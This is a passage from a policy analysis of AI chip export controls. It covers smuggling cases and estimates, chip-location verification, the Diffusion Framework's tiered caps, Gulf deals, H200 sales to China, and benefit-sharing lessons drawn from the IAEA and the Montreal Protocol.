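Smuggled chips often begin with a legal sale. A distributor sells to a reseller, the reseller sells to a company in a third country, and that company passes the chips to a Chinese buyer. The company in the third country may be a front posing as an ordinary data-centre operator. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know that it plans to divert the goods. When there are warning signs, they must ask questions, and they cannot escape liability by refusing to look.

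American law also covers foreign resellers, but investigators need help from other governments to see a foreign firm's records or enter its warehouse. This makes countries that chips pass through valuable members of a coalition, even if they make none of the controlled inputs.

The United States has brought several large cases since 2025. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with shipping Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), prosecutors say an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million of equipment went to China within a few weeks. They also allege that the defendants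 used dummy servers to fool inspectors. On 1 October 2026, agents arrested the owner of the Californian firm Earthmade Computer in a case involving more than $300 million of servers.

Most of these allegations remain unproven, and they also came late. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, notes that investigators reconstructed the Los Angeles and Earthmade shipments from records months or years later.

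### How many chips have reached China

Researchers have to estimate the total from the cases that come to light. They often convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would give the same computing power.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
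| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) extrapolated from known cases and estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods of estimating how many chips have been diverted. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diverted chips come to light. This method gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each probably sells, and gives 700,000.

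The detection rate matters most, but nobody knows it. Epoch AI based its figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it gives the top of the range as 80% in one place and 60% in another. The tally of known cases is also fragile, because Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia has "counted every one" of its chips there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted no chips.

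The three estimates agree partly because they share material. Epoch AI also took its dealer numbers from CNAS. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing capacity. The controls would then have let through a large supply of chips, while still forcing buyers to pay more and do without the manufacturer's support.

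### The agencies that enforce the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security had a total budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not give the Bureau the resources it needs, and they also blame outdated technology. They suggest that the Bureau accredit private auditors to inspect data centres and check exporters' records, so that enforcement can expand without many more government staff. No such system exists yet, and auditors paid by exporters might be reluctant to report violations for fear of losing a client.

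The Senate has passed a bill that would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their evidence. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Bureau would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible tip. This could help especially with front companies, because their employees know things that don't appear in shipping papers.

### Rented computing

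Smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies use remotely. In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but did not say whether this included chips rented to such an entity. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Southeast Asia then grew to serve Chinese customers.

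The November 2026 rule requires a licence for such rentals above a set amount of computing power, even if the data centre installed the chips before the customer arrived. Operators already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The United States now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the supplier reports the shipment.

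A legal challenge may overturn some or all of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau used to advise that providing computing power was not an export. The Bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. Yet the Bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited the practice. Allies would find the rule hard to copy because their powers over services are narrow.

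### Checking where chips are

A chip can help prove its own location by answering a signal. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance is

d = 200 × t / 2,

where t is the round trip in milliseconds. A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than about 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out China. A smuggler can make a reply slower but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows.

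Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and unintrusive, though nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. It does not work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. They would use it for continuous monitoring, follow up on odd results by video, and reserve costly site visits for the riskiest cases. They also propose asking buyers to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. None of these checks reveal who is renting a chip or what it is computing.

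The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad, but would let it choose inspections or company records instead of location signals. It would not require a remote off switch. Eastland reports that by early December the bill was waiting for a vote in the same defence package as the MATCH Act.

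Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be unannounced. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case supports the objection.

The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), though he has nothing in writing. On 30 November, however, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are.

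The software covers more than 100,000 chips, while Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 466,000 by the end of 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations during audits. Smugglers will not install the software, so Nvidia or the Bureau would have to look for chips that should be reporting but are not. To do that, they need a reliable record of every chip sold.

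### Signs that a rule is failing

Trade figures can give an early warning. A country that imports far more AI servers than its data centres have electricity to run is probably storing them or sending them elsewhere. A hundred thousand H100s need more than 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Inspectors could compare chip imports with power use in Malaysia, where the trade minister has said data centres will have to disclose both, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

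Black-market prices also help show whether the controls are working. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If this premium shrinks while Chinese demand stays strong and China has gained no legal source of similar chips, smuggled chips are getting through. The number of prosecutions is a poorer guide, because it rises both when smuggling grows and when investigators improve.

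For chipmaking tools, members should watch for a jump in orders before a rule takes effect, sales that move to another member after one member refuses them, and large shipments of lithography parts to a country with no advanced factories. Customs agencies already collect most of these figures, but each government sees only its own half of a trade, so members would have to pool their records to find discrepancies.

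## Allocating chips and data-centre capacity

Once a coalition can track chips, it has to decide how many each country may have. Members will want chips for themselves, friendly countries will want to buy them, and a coalition that offers access in return for good conduct needs a way to set the amount.

A coalition could sort countries into tiers, cap what each may buy, or approve trustworthy companies wherever they build. It could also negotiate with one government at a time, sell permits, or jointly own data centres and divide the computing time. The United States combined several of these methods in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a January 2025 rule that it withdrew before companies had to comply. The Framework is probably still the most detailed plan any government has published for dividing AI chips among countries.

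### The Framework's three tiers

The Framework required a licence to send advanced chips to any country but exempted or favoured certain buyers. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), put the United States and 18 allies in the top tier. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence after promising not to pass them to buyers outside the tier. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA counts 22 of these, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Sales to the bottom tier faced a presumption of denial. Every other country was in the middle tier.

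A buyer in the middle tier could place a small order without a licence, or apply for an ordinary licence, which officials would normally grant until the country reached its cap. A company that met strict security standards could also become a "national validated end user" and receive a much larger allowance of its own.

The rule stated these limits in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

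| Limit in the middle tier | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with the largest increase for government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved company, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

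Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* also puts the country cap at 50,000 chips. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) puts the cap for an approved company at 320,000.

The country cap attracted the most attention but covered only buyers without special approval. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, once a company had its own allowance, its chips would no longer count against the country's cap. A country with two approved companies could therefore have had 640,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, on top of the capped 50,000. Approval usually depended on an arrangement between the two governments. The company also had to remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain, so the larger allowance required taking a side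 between the United States and China.

Companies from the top tier could apply for a "universal" authorisation to build data centres in the middle tier. They could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 in a single middle-tier country, more than all of that country's unapproved buyers together could have bought.

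### What 50,000 chips can train

The country cap can be converted into the size of model that a country could have trained. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so a well-run job gets perhaps 40% of their peak performance. Fifty thousand H100s running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) would then perform

50,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. A middle-tier country using every chip its cap allowed would have needed nearly ten months for the same training run, or about five months if it had doubled the cap by giving assurances. An approved company using its full 2027 allowance would have needed about six and a half weeks.

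In practice the cap would have been tighter than this, because a country's chips would have belonged to many unrelated buyers, few of whom would have lent them to a national project. But a developer that trained its model with 8-bit arithmetic could have done up to twice as much computation with the same allocation. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same for both.

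Because the rule capped processing power, not the number of chips, a country could not have enlarged its allocation by waiting for faster chips. But better training methods would have let it train more capable models with the same allocation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough to match Grok 4 about 13 months after its release (3^1.08 ≈ 3.3). If that estimate is right, the cap could have kept a country about a year behind the frontier of mid-2025, but it could not have kept the country below a fixed level of capability indefinitely.

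The cap would also have shrunk relative to what leading companies were using. The Bureau set no amounts for the years after 2027, saying that security needs and the industry were changing too quickly. A percentage limit like the 7% rule avoids this problem because it grows with the company, but it also allows the largest companies the most capacity abroad.

### Fairness and gaming

Every middle-tier country had the same cap whatever its size, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out. India would have had one H100-equivalent for every 29,000 people, and Luxembourg about one for every 13. A cap based on population would have been fairer to India but would have reserved many chips for countries without the electricity to run them, while one based on economic output would have favoured countries that were already rich. Chips exported before 2025 also did not count towards the cap, so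 early buyers could still claim a full allocation.

The top tier included only 10 of the 27 members of the European Union. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, were in the middle tier with countries not allied with the United States. A coalition that expects all of these countries to enforce its rules would struggle to explain why some of them cannot buy freely, especially in a single market where goods normally cross borders without checks.

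Companies could have used small orders to get around the cap, because the Bureau counted only licensed exports towards it. Thirty companies that each ordered the maximum allowed without a licence would have obtained slightly more in a year than a whole country's cap. To prevent this, the rule combined all purchases by the same ultimate owner and required exporters to give notice of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. This would have caught a careless group of subsidiaries, but probably not front companies with different owners on paper.

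An approved company could also have cheated by selling chips illegally, reporting them as broken and buying replacements, because chips that it lost, broke or resold stopped counting towards its limit. The rule required an inventory twice a year and let officials visit, but the Bureau has had trouble finding enough inspectors for the controls it already enforces.

Company authorisations have an advantage over country caps because an official can check the security and ownership of one data-centre operator much more easily than those of every buyer in a country such as Brazil. But large American firms are best placed to meet the standards for authorisation, so a country may host a lot of computing power that it doesn't control.

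### From caps back to bargaining

The government justified the Framework by citing both the dangers and the benefits of AI. In the preamble, which FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces from the Federal Register, officials warned that advanced models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. They also thought that trusted users working under secure conditions could use the same models to improve health care and education. Nvidia replied that the rules "would do nothing to enhance US security", according to Semafor. The company stood to lose sales, but its objection to the bureaucracy was reasonable, since the rule extended a licence requirement to every country.

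Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) predicted that the concerns behind the rule would keep motivating officials under President Trump. They did, but the new administration rejected the rule's method. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) came out on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Officials never applied the caps, so nobody knows whether buyers would have evaded them or whether more governments would have offered assurances to get them raised.

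In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI exports programme. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and software for foreign customers, and the government helps the ones it selects with financing and diplomacy. The programme sets no national quotas. It reflects a different view, that the United States gains when a country builds on American technology and loses when it turns to Huawei.

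### The Gulf agreements

The largest bilateral deals have been in the Gulf. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Emirati technology group, and the rest to American companies building data centres there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

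G42's share would have been about 300,000 chips over three years, close to the Framework's limit for an approved company, although the newer chips are several times as powerful as H100s. The deal departed from the Framework more in how the country qualified than in how much hardware a national champion would get. Under the Framework, any company outside the bottom tier could apply under published security standards, whereas the UAE got its chips through a negotiation that other countries could not easily repeat.

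On 10 July 2026 the United States went further and let the UAE government and approved companies import advanced chips without a licence. The companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*). The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its US investments, which the department valued at more than $1 trillion. The UAE became the first Arab country to receive the export status that Washington gives its most trusted partners, according to Ata's *Major US boost for UAE*. In *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, Varghese expects the change to speed up energy, space and infrastructure projects as well as AI.

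A negotiated deal can fit a particular country, and the two governments can revise it when better chips arrive. It can also reward cooperation unrelated to AI, such as offering bases near Iran or a trillion dollars of investment. This is useful to Washington, but it gives countries that cannot offer these things, like Brazil, little reason to tighten customs checks or improve the security of their data centres.

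### Access after the November 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule brought back a kind of tier system, but without caps. Officials chose five countries for extra licensing because chips might leak to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower export status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the UAE also needs licences, except for transactions involving only preapproved companies and agencies.

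The rule removed the Framework's exemption for small orders. A Malaysian university that wants a few data-centre chips may therefore need a licence, while an American company can ship thousands to its own data centre nearby if the supplier reports them. The rule exempts computing rented to Chinese companies for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks posts or products for users. The same chips can train a language model, so an operator would have to monitor what its customer was running.

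Membership of Pax Silica has not guaranteed easier access. Singapore was one of the seven founding signatories and is now on the list of five countries. Holland & Knight warns that chip designers in Israel, another founding signatory, cannot qualify for one of the two kinds of approval that let factories ship the designers' advanced chips freely. The UAE joined later than Singapore but has easier access. The Bureau may have good evidence about diversion through Singapore, but governments deciding whether to join will notice that signing the declaration did not keep Singapore off the list.

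The rule may not last in its present form. The Bureau said it was written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale sees as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

American policy on sales to China has changed even more often. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the limits the United States set in 2023. The Commerce Department began requiring a licence for it anyway in April 2025, then agreed that summer to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200 to China if the government received 25%. The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20 and about the same as an H100.

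The January 2026 rule caps China's H200 purchases at half of American purchases, so Chinese buyers could have 50,000 for every 100,000 sold in the United States. Those 50,000 chips have as much processing power as the Framework would have let an ordinary middle-tier country import in three years. The cap adjusts to the size of the American market, but its effect depends on how officials count sales. The Chinese quota will shrink as American buyers move to newer chips if officials count each year separately, but if they add up all past American sales, China could go on buying H200s long after Americans have stopped.

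According to the Federal Register, the exporter must also show that chips for China will not take factory capacity away from American customers. Customers in Japan or Europe have no such guarantee, so they could wait longer for chips while Chinese buyers receive theirs. The Gain AI Act, which Nvidia and the White House kept out of the 2025 defence package, would have gone further by giving American companies first refusal on AI chips. A coalition could do the same but would have to give priority to customers in all its member countries.

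Supporters of these sales argue that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips will depend on American technology and give less business to Huawei. Clayton and colleagues' work on coercion offers some support for this, since customers who expect to keep buying have less reason to look for alternatives. But a supplier that bans a chip in April and licenses it in July does not lead customers to expect that. Eastland reports that Nvidia has now stopped selling the H200 to China and told investors to expect no revenue there, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. So far the H200 policy has produced little of the dependence its supporters wanted.

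### Fees and auctions

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government needed another way to collect its 25%. The H200 rule's testing requirement brings China-bound chips into the United States, and LexBlog describes a 25% tariff on imports of a narrow class of advanced chips, defined partly by their TPP. The tariff's official justification, published on GovInfo, is that the United States depends too much on foreign semiconductors, which has little to do with how many chips China should have.

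A fee does not limit quantity unless it is high enough to put buyers off. Chinese buyers may already pay far more than an extra 25% for smuggled chips, so many would probably accept the fee. The fee also gives the government that collects it a reason to keep allowing sales. MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips* reports that some analysts thought Nvidia could make as much as $30 billion in a year from the planned sales. A quarter of that, $7.5 billion, would go to the US Treasury, and none would go to the Netherlands or Japan.

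In an auction, the coalition would fix the quantity and let the price vary. It might offer permits for 100,000 H100-equivalents a year to approved buyers, each of whom would state how many it wanted and at what price. The coalition would not have to guess how much each country can use, and it could offer fewer permits as training methods improved. But rich buyers would win most of the permits, since a Gulf investment fund could outbid any university in Africa. To offset this, the coalition could reserve some permits for countries in proportion to their population and spend the auction's income on computing for poorer members. It would also have to vet the bidders, because front companies buying for Chinese customers would often be willing to pay the most.

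### A jointly owned reserve

Members could instead keep the chips in jointly owned data centres and allocate computing time. The European Union already shares supercomputers in roughly this way. The EU and participating countries pay for the machines together, each country receives time in proportion to its contribution, and researchers apply for much of the rest. Belfield's allied project would share a frontier training programme, but shared data centres could also serve hospitals, companies and universities that want to train their own models.

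A reserve is harder to cheat than the other methods because users never take possession of a chip. If a country breaks the rules, the operators can close its account the same day. They can also see how much computing each user does, though they may need the user's cooperation to learn its purpose. As chips improve, the coalition can replace the hardware without changing each member's share of computing time.

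A group of countries could afford a reserve of 50,000 H100s, which would cost about $1.6 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give, excluding buildings and electricity. Control is a harder problem than cost, because the host country could seize the data or cut off a partner in a dispute. Governments outside the United States have already seen two of Anthropic's models go offline because of an American order. Members could reduce this risk by spreading sites across several countries, so that no site is large enough to give its host leverage over the other members. They would probably still want some chips at home for military and intelligence work.

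### The AI Overwatch Act and the allies' trust

In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2, despite opposition from Nvidia and the White House. According to MS NOW, the bill would give Congress 30 days to review licences to export advanced chips to China and certain other countries, and would let it block a sale by joint resolution. It would also cancel existing licences and ban such sales until the administration submitted a national security strategy for AI exports. Trusted American companies could still ship chips abroad if they kept control of them and met security standards.

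The power to block sales may be weaker than it sounds, because a president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress would usually need two-thirds majorities to stop a sale he supported. Congress has never blocked an arms export with the similar power it holds over those sales. The temporary ban would have more immediate effect, and the review would at least give allies advance notice of sales. By early December 2026 the bill was in the same defence package as the MATCH Act. When lawmakers moved in July to add it and two other chip bills to the package, China called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

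These policy changes make it harder to persuade allies to give up their own sales. When Washington asks the Dutch government to stop ASML repairing machines in China, the Dutch can point out that Washington has licensed Nvidia to sell China finished chips. American officials can answer that selling chips does less lasting harm than keeping chipmaking machines running. That is a good technical argument, but it also favours Nvidia. Allies may also worry that Washington will trade away the controls. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping during their September meeting.

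A coalition could address this by setting a common limit on sales to the restricted state and counting every member's exports against it. If the United States licensed 50,000 H200s for China, the other members would see the licence and could ask for a smaller American share the following year, or for permission to make some sales themselves. The United States would probably resist a limit on its own licences. But without one, the Netherlands and Japan would give up sales under rules that the largest seller could relax for itself at any time.

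## Transferring technology and sharing benefits with states that comply

Few governments will accept limits such as quotas and licences without getting something in return. Members of a coalition lose sales, pay for inspections and hold back their own developers. O'Keefe proposes compensating them by sharing benefits, which can mean chips, model access, know-how or money from AI. Uncommitted countries will compare the coalition's offer with China's. Sharing benefits would help answer the charge, also made against the Nuclear Suppliers Group, that a few rich suppliers are running a cartel.

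Suppliers can gain from sharing too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that sharing may appeal to leading AI states that want a larger part of the world market. The US Export-Import Bank already finances foreign purchases of American AI, but the total was only about $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025).

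### What a state keeps if it defects

O'Keefe wants benefits that strengthen the recipient but do not reward it for leaving. This is difficult because the most useful gifts are often the hardest to take back. A state that receives benefits has a material reason to keep the rules as long as

F + T > G,

where F is the value of the benefits it still expects, T is the value of what the supplier can take back, and G is what the state would gain by breaking the rules. Gifts that the supplier cannot recover add nothing to the left side. They can also raise G, for instance if the state can use donated chips to train a forbidden model.

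Suppose a coalition promises a country benefits worth $10 billion over ten years. If the coalition provides $1 billion of model access each year, a country that defects after three years loses the remaining $7 billion. If the coalition hands over $10 billion of chips and weights at the start and cannot recover them, the country loses nothing by defecting. Yearly access becomes a weaker incentive over time, however, because after nine years the country has only $1 billion left to lose. The coalition would therefore have to renew the offer well before it ran out.

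| Form of transfer | What the supplier can still do | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model access | Close the account at once | Work already done with the model |
| Reserved inference capacity | Give the capacity to someone else at once | Work already done with the model |
| Money | Stop future payments | Everything already paid |
| Chips at monitored sites | Stop repairs and replacements | The chips, if it seizes the site |
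| Model weights | Withhold newer versions | A working copy, permanently |
| Chipmaking know-how | Stop supplying machines and parts | The knowledge and the trained engineers |

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post on US strategy, explains that a supplier of hosted access can filter the model's answers, slow the service or end it. The recipient keeps any software or research it has already produced. It may also have used the answers to train an imitation of the model, a risk that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) gives as one reason developers restrict access. Reserved inference capacity is a guaranteed amount of computing for running models, so that a hospital, for example, does not have to wait behind richer customers. The supplier can withdraw this capacity as quickly as hosted access.

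Money comes next because a donor can stop paying but cannot recover what the recipient has spent. Dennis and colleagues note that recipients may prefer cash to gifts of the same value because they can spend it on whatever they need most. Recipients can also use the cash to buy chips from another supplier.

Chips at a monitored site lose value as they wear out and better ones appear, but a host that seized them could still make substantial use of them before then. With 50,000 H100s, for example, it might finish a large training run in about three months, before the loss of the supplier's support caused problems.

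*Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that nobody can contain a model's weights after release and that users can retrain the model to get round its safeguards. Giving the weights to one government in confidence is safer, but a single leak would have the same result as a public release. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests sharing models one to three generations behind the newest, or narrow models for tasks such as healthcare. The recipient would still keep its copy, but this would matter less with an older or narrower model.

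Chipmaking know-how lasts longest because engineers can pass it on and improve it. But a factory that uses foreign machines needs foreign parts, so the supplier would keep some influence over production for several years.

Recipients are likely to prefer the opposite end of this scale. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading AI state could let other states come to rely on its models and then threaten to cut off access. After the June 2026 order that took two of Anthropic's models offline, a government could reasonably prefer a billion dollars of chips to a billion dollars of hosted access.

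### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA's aid

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would help countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Governments founded that agency, the IAEA, in 1957. According to *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"* (Brown, 2012), one aim was to reduce countries' incentives to seek nuclear weapons. The United States also supplied research reactors, materials and training directly. It provided heavy water for the reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear explosion. By then India had the reactor, the plutonium and the trained scientists, so the suppliers could only refuse further help.

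The IAEA spent $93 million on aid to 122 countries and territories in 2007 through its technical cooperation programme, which funded projects such as controlling tsetse flies and breeding better crops. That is an average of about $760,000 each, enough for roughly 24 H100s at 2025 prices. O'Keefe says some people in developing countries understandably feel such programmes have fallen short, and he thinks an AI coalition would have to offer much more.

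The IAEA's technical cooperation programme attached few conditions to its help. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009) quotes the IAEA official in charge as saying that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in the programme. It found that India, Israel and Pakistan received about $24.6 million between 1997 and 2007 without joining the NPT. In 2007, nearly half of the programme's money went to states and territories that had not brought into force the additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

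Checks on the projects were also weak. American laboratories reviewed 1,565 proposals for weapons risks from 1998 to 2006, but had only a title for 97% of them. They flagged 43, and the IAEA approved 34 of those. Three projects in Iran directly concerned the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. But in 2006 the IAEA refused to help Iran with a heavy-water reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for weapons.

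Stricter conditions might have reduced support for the IAEA. GAO's earlier audit, *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety*, reported that most developing countries considered the agency's technical help as important as its inspections. If the agency had cut the aid, these countries might have been less willing to accept the inspectors.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, tested whether the aid encouraged weapons programmes. Using data on IAEA projects since 1972, they found that states that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They argue that the help made a weapons programme cheaper. But a government that already wanted a bomb was also more likely to ask for this help, so the correlation probably overstates the effect of the aid.

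Other researchers are less worried. Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons, for example because scientists who train abroad may never return. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* attributes much of the pattern in its title to governments that feared proliferation and acted to prevent it. If that is right, civilian aid can be fairly safe, but only while someone supervises it. The kind of aid also matters more than the amount. In AI, teaching a health ministry to use a model is like nuclear aid for breeding better crops, while teaching engineers to run a very large training cluster is closer to helping with the nuclear fuel cycle.

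### Centrifuges that the host cannot copy

A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs belonging to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. When Urenco's technology later went to France and the United States, the supplier kept the machines sealed, an arrangement known as "black box" supply. At a French plant that opened in 2010, for example, a specialist firm makes and installs the centrifuges. The French operator feeds in uranium and sells the enriched product, but its staff do not open the machines or see the drawings.

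This arrangement protects the design much better than the plant. A host that expelled the supplier could keep the centrifuges running, perhaps for years, and rearrange the pipes to make bomb-grade uranium, but it could not build more machines or replace broken ones. The French and American plants are also an easy test, because both countries already had nuclear weapons and knew how to enrich uranium. Russia supplied centrifuge plants to China from the 1990s, and China later built its own centrifuges, but it is unclear how much the Russian machines helped.

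An AI supplier could install sealed servers in another country and encrypt the weights so that only those servers could run the model. The host country would keep its data at home and would not depend on a foreign data centre. However, the seal would have to be much stronger than a centrifuge's, because someone who extracts the weights has the finished product, while someone who opens a centrifuge still has to manufacture thousands of them.

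Suppliers can also sell nuclear fuel while keeping the enrichment equipment at home. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) describes a series of proposals to guarantee fuel to countries that did not make their own. The IAEA now owns a reserve of enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that have kept their safeguards agreements and whose normal supply fails for political reasons. A similar reserve of computing capacity, in a country that neither the United States nor China controls, would make relying on hosted AI less risky for recipient countries.

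### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined restrictions on outsiders with help for poorer members more successfully than the nuclear regime has. It limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and aerosols. Members stopped importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting them to non-members in 1993. They also banned imports of certain products containing CFCs. They considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. An import ban on goods designed with uncertified AI would face the same difficulty.

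China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol and asked for help with the cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. It began with $160 million for three years, and members promised up to $80 million more if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had ten more years to phase out the chemicals, and they hold half the seats on the committee that runs the fund. Every UN member has since joined the protocol. The timing suggests the money mattered to China and India, though the threat to their trade makes it hard to say how much.

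The fund largely avoided O'Keefe's problem because it paid for equipment that did not use CFCs. A government that broke the rules would keep a modern refrigerator factory, but the factory would not help it make CFCs, so the benefits did not raise G in the formula. Electricity, internet connections and narrow medical software have the same advantage for an AI coalition, but many countries have a stronger desire for general-purpose models and chips, which lack it.

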